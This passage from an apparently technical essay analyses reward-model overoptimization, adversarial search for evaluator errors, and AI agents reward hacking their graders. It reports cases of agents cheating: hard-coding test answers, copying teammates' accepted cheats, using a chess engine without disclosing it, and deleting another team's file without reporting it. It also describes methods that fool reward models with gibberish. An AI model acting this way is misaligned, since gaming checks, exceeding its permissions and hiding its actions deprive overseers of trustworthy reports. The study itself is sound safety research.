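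More optimization can still overcome an ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K against the combined judgments of several evaluators. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Much the same happened with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators overrated. This is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's objection than the best-of-512 results, because the model could adapt to the ensemble.

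Afrin and Shihab also tried to measure the shared error with outside evidence. They compared the ensemble with two separate measures of true value whose errors are unrelated, then calculated an upper limit on the variance of the ensemble's error. On GSM8K, one measure was whether the final answer was correct. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance they were trying to measure was 0.017, so the resulting limits ruled nothing out. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs, and most tasks have no exact answer to check against.

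## Directed search for inputs a reward model overrates

Best-of-N finds an overrated answer only if the base policy happens to write one. *Directed search* uses gradients or earlier scores to choose what to try next, so it can move toward the evaluator's errors step by step. The third objection to the logarithmic rule is that capable optimizers search this way and an allowance for chance errors is too small for the errors they find.

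### One step along the gradient

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. An evaluator scores the image by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The weights are independent normal draws with mean zero. Someone can move each number up or down by the same amount, too small for a person to notice. The image's true value stays the same, so any change in its score is error.

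If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel. Let σ be the standard deviation of the resulting change in score. The gradient of this score is its list of weights, so it gives the best direction for every number at once, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. One step in those directions raises the score by about 44σ on average. Random drawing would find that combination of directions once in 2³⁰⁷² tries, a number with 925 digits.

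*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this argument to explain why tiny, well-chosen changes to an image can fool a classifier. The effect of the gradient step grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) describes the hypothesis that deep networks, though not linear, are nearly linear over large regions, which would explain why simple algorithms find such changes so easily.

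The search scores only one altered image, so if N counts scored images, N = 1 and the logarithmic rule gives an allowance of zero. As with the 20 switches, N has to count everything the search could reach, which here means all 2³⁰⁷² patterns. The allowance is then 65σ, which is enough.

The rule is still correct, but the allowance is too large to use. Suppose a clear photograph of a cat scores 20σ above the cutoff for "cat". Random changes would almost never push it below the cutoff, but one gradient step would. Subtracting 65σ from every score would make the classifier reject altered images that wrongly score as cats, but it would also make it reject the clear photograph.

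### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied whether a KL penalty is enough protection when the reward model's score is the sum of true value and an error. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Their light-tailed errors include those with exponential tails, so being light-tailed is a weaker condition than the one behind the logarithmic rule.

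By their first theorem, if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. This follows from comparing how much a change to the policy increases KL divergence with how much it raises the average score.

1. Suppose the base policy writes answers overrated by at least t with probability q. A new policy that writes them a fraction α of the time has a KL divergence of about α·ln(α/q).
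2. These answers add at least about α·t to the average score. If the policy sets α to c/t, the gain is at least about c, whatever t is.
3. For exponential tails, ln(1/q) grows in proportion to t, so the KL cost of this gain levels off at a fixed amount. For heavier tails, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks toward zero as t increases.

The table gives an example in which the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. In every row, the average score rises by about 15 points.

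| Size of error exploited (t) | Base probability | New probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would take at least 112 nats. In the last row, the policy behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so its average true value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning an enormous score with no real benefit. Another of their theorems extends the result to language models. Because the score depends only on the finished text, a policy can raise the probability of every answer above the threshold by the same factor, with the same KL divergence.

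The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether training could find one, Kwa and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on a deliberately flawed reward. The reward was the sum of one reward model's score, which they treated as the true value, and a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often an answer contained the word "the". The training program adjusted the KL penalty to target a fixed KL divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the reward passed a billion.

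Capping the reward would have prevented this, but a cap can introduce a different error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### When true value keeps rising

With light-tailed errors, a limit on KL divergence caps the gain in score, as in the change-of-measure bound. Kwa and colleagues also state that if these errors are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit.

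Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the factor exp(score/λ) that the best policy applies to each answer's probability splits into exp(true value/λ) times exp(error/λ). If the two are independent, the second factor doesn't affect how true values are distributed. Average true value therefore rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward model and the same λ. For example, if true value and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1 and λ is 0.2, each rises by 5 points, at a cost of 25 nats. Half of the apparent gain is error, but the other half is real. (The theorem's wording admits exponential tails, but the result needs lighter ones. With exponential errors, a weak enough penalty leaves no best policy, because scores can rise without limit.)

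The tail of the error matters in the same way when a searcher picks at random among the answers that score above a threshold. If errors are independent, then as the threshold rises, average true value returns to the base level when their tail is heavy enough and rises without limit when it is lighter than exponential. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 65,536 draws. True value kept rising with normal errors, but in five of six combinations with heavier tails it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 draws and then fell. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also proved, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful.

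Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores answers worth between −1 and 1 with a normal error of variance 4, and scores all others exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre answers, because only those answers can be lucky. As the threshold rises, average true value approaches 1 instead of rising without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better of the mediocre answers need less luck to pass.)

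The result is even worse in an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), where the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors and optimization drives true value to zero, its lowest possible level.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this kind of dependence. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows that, when answers are either right or wrong, going from one draw to two helps if a right answer usually outscores a wrong one, which is what accuracy tests on pairs of answers measure. But with very many draws, the upper tails determine the outcome. *Whether or Where?* ranks the heaviest tail first among explanations for an extreme score, the largest spread second, and the highest true value third.

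Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and true value also explains why true scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, even though reward models generally appear to be light-tailed.

### Tests on two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model.

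Scores were approximately normal for the smaller model on random strings and for Starling on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the evidence there was ambiguous. Texts written by a chat model are more relevant because a developer would start training from that kind of policy.

Random sampling can't reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a gradient-guided search for texts that Starling scored highly. The best text scored only 2.24, and its probability under Llama was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. Kwa and colleagues report that its average reward would increase by 0.0257.

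That figure is correct only if Llama's average reward is −0.33. The printed calculation subtracts 0.33 from 2.24, as if the average were positive, which would give a gain of 0.019. The conclusion is the same either way. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's answers. If the scores are normally distributed, those answers average almost five standard deviations above the mean.

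For these two models, the measurements are evidence against the third objection. Gradient-guided search found no answer with a score nearly high enough to make up for how improbable the answer was, so a KL penalty would have discouraged the policy from producing what the search found.

But both models are small and old by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. A light-tailed score also doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for a light-tailed score to have a heavy-tailed error. They also think the errors probably depend on true value, in which case light tails are not enough to keep true value rising.

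### Newer measurements of the tail

Newer reward models' scores on random samples also look light-tailed. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, had a small language model complete partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. They scored 5,000 completions of each partial solution with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. But 5,000 samples show the tail only out to about 8.5 nats, and a reinforcement learning policy may go much further.

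Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested every possible one-token answer instead of a sample. They used ten reward models, with vocabularies of up to 256,000 tokens, to score answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In all ten, the scores had a longer tail on the high side than on the low side.

For the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the best token was "LOVE". It scored 4.6, about seven standard deviations above the average token. If the scores had been independent and normally distributed, the best of 256,000 tokens would have been about 4.6 standard deviations above average. But a good answer to the question should stand out from a vocabulary full of code fragments and punctuation, so the high score doesn't show that the errors have a heavy tail.

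Christian and colleagues then used gradients to search for longer answers. The highest score they found for this model was about 9.7, roughly twice that of the best single token. The answer with that score was ungrammatical and contained stray symbols, but it was still recognizably about love. As with Starling, directed search found higher scores but not an enormous one.

### Reinforcement learning as a search for errors

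Reinforcement learning can search using only the reward model's scores, and it can keep improving on what it finds. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used it to look for errors in three large reward models. They trained a policy to write answers that the target model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. They also trained a comparison policy on the target's score alone, for three times the training length that gave the best results.

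The table shows how often each method led the target to prefer the worse of two answers. People judged which answer was worse in about 50 pairs per method.

| Target reward model | Training on its score alone | Search for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

The three reward models had different errors. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another didn't penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third gave higher scores to answers without punctuation. Policies trained on the score alone often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. So the reward models had serious errors that ordinary training had mostly not reached, at least in runs of that length.

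A policy can also find extreme errors in a reward model without using a second reward model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on a standard benchmark. They removed the policy's tendency to produce normal language and used no KL penalty. The resulting gibberish scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random tokens. All 800 test outputs outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question.

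The size of this error can be compared with the image example. The scores of random texts have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points, estimated from the gap between the highest and lowest of eight. Random text and optimized gibberish are equally worthless, so the difference between their scores is an error of about 70 standard deviations.

The logarithmic rule can still cover directed search if it counts every possible text as searched. For texts of 2,048 tokens, that is about 128,000²⁰⁴⁸ possibilities, which gives a penalty of about 220 standard deviations, or 140 points. But GPT-5's answers score only 21 points above random text, so a penalty that large would make the score useless for recognizing good answers.

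This result doesn't contradict the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, because an error can be very large without being heavy-tailed. Suppose a base policy assigned each token of the gibberish about the same probability as Llama assigned the tokens of Starling's best text, a negative log-probability of about 10 nats each. Writing the gibberish 1% of the time would then add about 200 nats of KL divergence but only a quarter of a point to the average score of a policy that otherwise matched GPT-5. A KL penalty could easily prevent that. The actual divergence may be much lower, though, because the gibberish was repetitive and language models readily continue a repeated pattern.

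### Search under a penalty

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of attack with a KL penalty, using the same reward model, a smaller policy and shorter texts. The target reward model's score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The target's scores also developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has.

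That tail comes from the policy during training, when some answers may exploit an error and others may not. A light tail measured before training may therefore be a poor predictor of the scores a developer will see during training. The theorems on catastrophic Goodhart assume that errors are heavy-tailed under the base policy, which this evidence doesn't establish.

Rényi divergences of order above 1 penalize large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL does. The order-2 version is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. In the table with errors of 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000, it rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 18.4 nats, while KL falls almost to zero. The order-2 penalty for exploiting errors therefore grows as they become rarer and larger.

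Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a limit on such a divergence caps the gain in score whenever the chance of an error above t falls at least as fast as exp(−tᶿ), up to constants, for some positive θ. This condition covers some heavy tails, but not power laws. Best-of-N is also safer than KL alone implies, because it can't make any answer more than N times as likely. Its gain grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/θ), so if θ is one half, going from a thousand draws to a million makes the bound about four times as large.

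In the attack experiment, Rényi penalties of order 2 and order 4 reduced the heavy tail, and the two reward models' scores rose together and then leveled off. But every penalty had the same weight, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL. The Rényi penalties were therefore stricter than a KL penalty, and some of the improvement may have come from that.

### Training on the errors

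Another response is to correct the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad answers they had found to its training data, each paired with a better answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then repeated the process on the new model, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the corrected model with ordinary reinforcement learning kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The whole procedure took about three times as much compute as standard training.

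The same experiments help explain why penalties for disagreement often do little in ordinary use. Bukharin and colleagues measured disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the second reward model's score from the target model's score. The correlation between this measure and quality was only −0.05 on ordinary answers, but −0.70 on answers found by directed search. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign of serious errors but a poor guide to small differences between ordinary answers.

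The repair covers only errors that the search can find. Like a penalty for disagreement, the search misses any answer that both reward models overrate.

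## AI agents that exploit their graders

Gradient search and reinforcement learning find an evaluator's errors by trying things and seeing how they score. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, may be able to find these errors before it submits anything. It can often read the instructions, the tests and its teammates' earlier work, and it can reason about what the grader will accept. When an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work, researchers call it *reward hacking*, or cheating.

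### Why a cheat is unlike noise

Suppose a grader runs each program on 400 test cases and reports the share it passes. Random variation in the choice of cases gives the score a standard deviation (σ) of at most 2.5 points, so for a search over 1,000 programs the logarithmic rule gives an allowance of 9.3 points. An agent that can read the cases then writes a program that only stores the 400 expected answers. The program scores 100% but fails on all other cases, so the error is 100 points, or 40σ.

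Rerunning the test or resubmitting the program gives 100% again. Enlarging the test to 40,000 cases makes the problem slightly worse, because it cuts σ to 0.25 points and the allowance to less than one point, while an agent that can read the test still gets a score 100 points too high. An allowance scaled to the grader's ordinary error shrinks as the grader becomes more precise, but greater precision doesn't reduce the error from cheating.

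The union bound still holds if N counts every program the agent might have written after reading the cases. With ten possible answers to each of the 400 cases, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ answer keys, so the allowance is 107 points on a 100-point scale. This is the same as the leaderboard problem, except that the agent reads the labels directly instead of inferring them from scores.

Test cases the agent can't see would expose this program, but not a cheat that relies on a flaw in the grader itself.

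### The Gray Swan results

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and its main figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

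The table gives some of the rates and, for each, the chance of at least one cheat in a batch of independent runs if every run has that rate.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in 10 runs | At least one cheat in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 78% | over 99.9% |
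| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The lowest rates come from very few cheating runs. With five runs of each of 25 scenarios, a single cheating run would give a rate of 0.8%. Some scenarios probably had more runs, since GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

The 55% also assumes that the risk is the same on every task. An average of 0.8% could equally come from one scenario in which the agent cheats in a fifth of its runs and 24 in which it never does. A search of a hundred runs per task would then almost certainly include cheating in that one scenario, which is 4% of tasks instead of 55%. A developer who knew which tasks were affected could deal with them separately.

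### When the search selects the cheat

A batch that contains a cheat doesn't always return it. Some of the behavior that Gray Swan counts wouldn't raise the score from a given grader, and the grader might catch the rest. If a cheat does get the top score, whether it is returned depends on how many honest runs get the same score.

Suppose a grader marks each run of a task as pass or fail. Each run passes honestly with probability h and by cheating with probability c, and the developer picks at random among the runs that pass. If any run passes, the chance that the developer picks a cheating run is c/(c + h). The number of runs doesn't affect this chance, only the chance that at least one run passes. The table sets c to 0.8%.

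| Honest success per run | Cheats among passing runs | Best of 100 returns a cheat | Best of 10,000 returns a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 55% | 99% |

Cheats are a small share of the passing attempts on an easy task, but almost all of them on a task that the agent solves honestly only once in 10,000 attempts. Developers most need a wide search on these harder tasks. If the grader gives partial credit, a cheat that gets full marks beats every honest attempt that doesn't.

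In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited the records of 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passing runs involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so the pass rate overstated their honest performance by 15 points. These figures are averages over all runs, with no selection of winners, so the logarithmic rule would not have corrected for the overstatement. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although it rose for four models.

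Since subtracting the same penalty from every score leaves the cheat ranked first, the developer has to identify cheats and remove them. If an audit misses a share m of cheats and never rejects honest work, cheats make up mc/(mc + h) of the runs that pass. Even if the audit caught 99% of cheats, 44% of the runs that passed would still be cheats in the last row of the table.

The formula also implies that the audit's miss rate, m, must fall in proportion to the breadth of the search. A search needs about 1/h runs to have a good chance of finding one honest success. To keep cheats below half of the accepted results, m must be below h/c, which is 1/(cN) for a search of N = 1/h runs. With c at 0.8%, the audit must miss fewer than one cheat in 80 when N is 10,000 and fewer than one in 8,000 when N is a million. Over that hundredfold increase in breadth, the logarithmic rule would raise the penalty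 by only about a fifth.

### Agents that copy one another

The runs described so far were independent, but agents that work in teams can see what their teammates submitted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one of those submissions is a cheat. Its 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents running six frontier models, mostly OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

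Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code to fit particular tests, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

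Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' previous submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

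Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These were live teams, so part of the difference could come from some problems being easier to cheat on than others. A later experiment removed that possibility by planting the cheats. Without a planted cheat, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with one accepted cheat in the file, 96% did. The same change took gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%.

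Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. A rejected cheat still contains working code that passes the faulty test, so a search that keeps its failures on record for later agents to learn from also shows them how to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted correct code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the rate was only 12% by that round. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated,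 so cheating does not always spread.

The logarithmic rule holds even when errors are shared, so copying alone does not break it. But the proof requires the distribution of each agent's error during the search, and a developer is likely to have measured it on agents working alone. In Vaid's experiments, that developer would have planned for a cheating rate of 7% and seen 94%.

For illustration, suppose each of 100 agents has a 0.8% chance of cheating in the first round, and 94% of them copy any accepted cheat in the second. The first round has a 55% chance of containing a cheat, so the average rate of cheating rises from 0.8% to about 52%. (GPT-6.2 Astra was not among Vaid's models, and may copy much less.) When most of the agents submit the same idea, the search's effective breadth falls, so a formula based on breadth would give a smaller penalty just as the typical error became larger.

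The spread of the cheat also makes some of the usual remedies less reliable. If agents are independent and rarely cheat, a developer who discards a suspicious winner can probably trust the runner-up, but once the cheat has spread, the runner-up has probably used it too. Agreement between agents also stops being evidence, just as unanimous evaluators can all be wrong. Searching for duplicate code might not reveal the problem either, since every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code.

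### Turner's case against searching over evaluations

None of this shows that a capable agent must look for flaws in its grader. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the danger comes from a particular design, in which one part of a system proposes plans solely to get high grades from another part. Turner thinks this design is unnecessary, and put the chance at about 95% that nobody will train a grader secure against a proposer of similar intelligence.

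The argument uses two imaginary children. Their mother makes the first care about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard, and the second care about working hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that her ratings also depend on things other than work, such as her crush on his gym teacher, and he starts to exploit this. The second child could discover the same weakness but has no reason to exploit it.

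An agent like the second child still picks the plan that seems best, so it still suffers from the optimizer's curse. Turner argues that the severity of the curse depends on the search. If someone considers a few research projects and happens to be in a bad mood while thinking about one of them, the resulting error is modest. The error becomes severe when the search covers every possible plan, including those that happen to exploit flaws in the evaluation. Turner sees no reason for a sensible agent to search that way, because it can choose what to think about, and an agent that wants real results would not spend its time on plans that seem good only because they fool its own judgment.

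If Turner is right, the logarithmic rule might work well for such an agent. The agent would compare relatively few plans, and their errors would be close to the ordinary ones the rule was designed for.

This defense is incomplete because the agent is not always the only searcher. A developer who runs 100 copies of an honest agent and keeps the highest-scoring result reintroduces the search over evaluations. This can select a bad result even if no copy wants a high grade, as long as one occasionally does something the grader overrates, such as misunderstanding the task. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem because it strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Turner distinguishes grading an agent during training from building an agent that cares about grades, and the first need not produce the second. Grading during training does sometimes produce bad habits, however. Faisal describes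 Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

### How much the differences between models show

The wide spread in Gray Swan's results favors Turner on whether ability alone leads agents to exploit their graders. The strongest models didn't cheat the most, as they should have if ability were the only cause. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. But according to the news site CyberScoop, the institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training and alignment methods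 are responsible.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers a cleaner comparison because it covers two open models with similar ability to find exploits. The research group trained both on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the problems in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. So an agent may be capable of finding a flaw but usually not exploit it, like Turner's second child.

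Some agents search for ways to deceive their graders, but an agent can also exploit a grader because it takes the grader's verdict as the rule. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It also quotes a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with a stated rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Many of Vaid's agents wrote that earlier acceptances showed the approach was allowed. Written reasoning may not reveal what caused the behavior, but Vaid's experiments with labels also suggest that past acceptance influenced the agents, since they copied an identical cheat much more often when it was labeled "accepted".

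That makes the rates sensitive to the wording of the task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess as a test of "your ability" with a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", it used the engine in none of five games. Five games can't exclude a rate as high as 45%, but they still show a large drop. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* also found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less in board games when they had a workable honest alternative, and more as that alternative got worse. Vaid's problems offered no honest way to pass, so the 94% is probably near the top of the range. The same finding implies that c rises as h falls, which would make the hard rows of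 the best-of-N table worse than they look.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the best single case for Turner's side. In Vaid's experiments, it saw a teammate's accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But it also cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and Vaid notes that in another group's study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's good behavior in one setting is therefore limited evidence of how it will behave in another. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) also raises the possibility that training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that developers report.

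A low cheating rate also gives much less reassurance in a wide search than in a single run. An agent that cheats once in 125 runs is fairly trustworthy if someone uses it once and checks the work. But for the task with one honest success in 10,000 attempts, c would have to be below 0.01% before most of the passing runs were honest. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs on similar tasks without a single accepted cheat, and agents that will work in teams have to be tested in teams.
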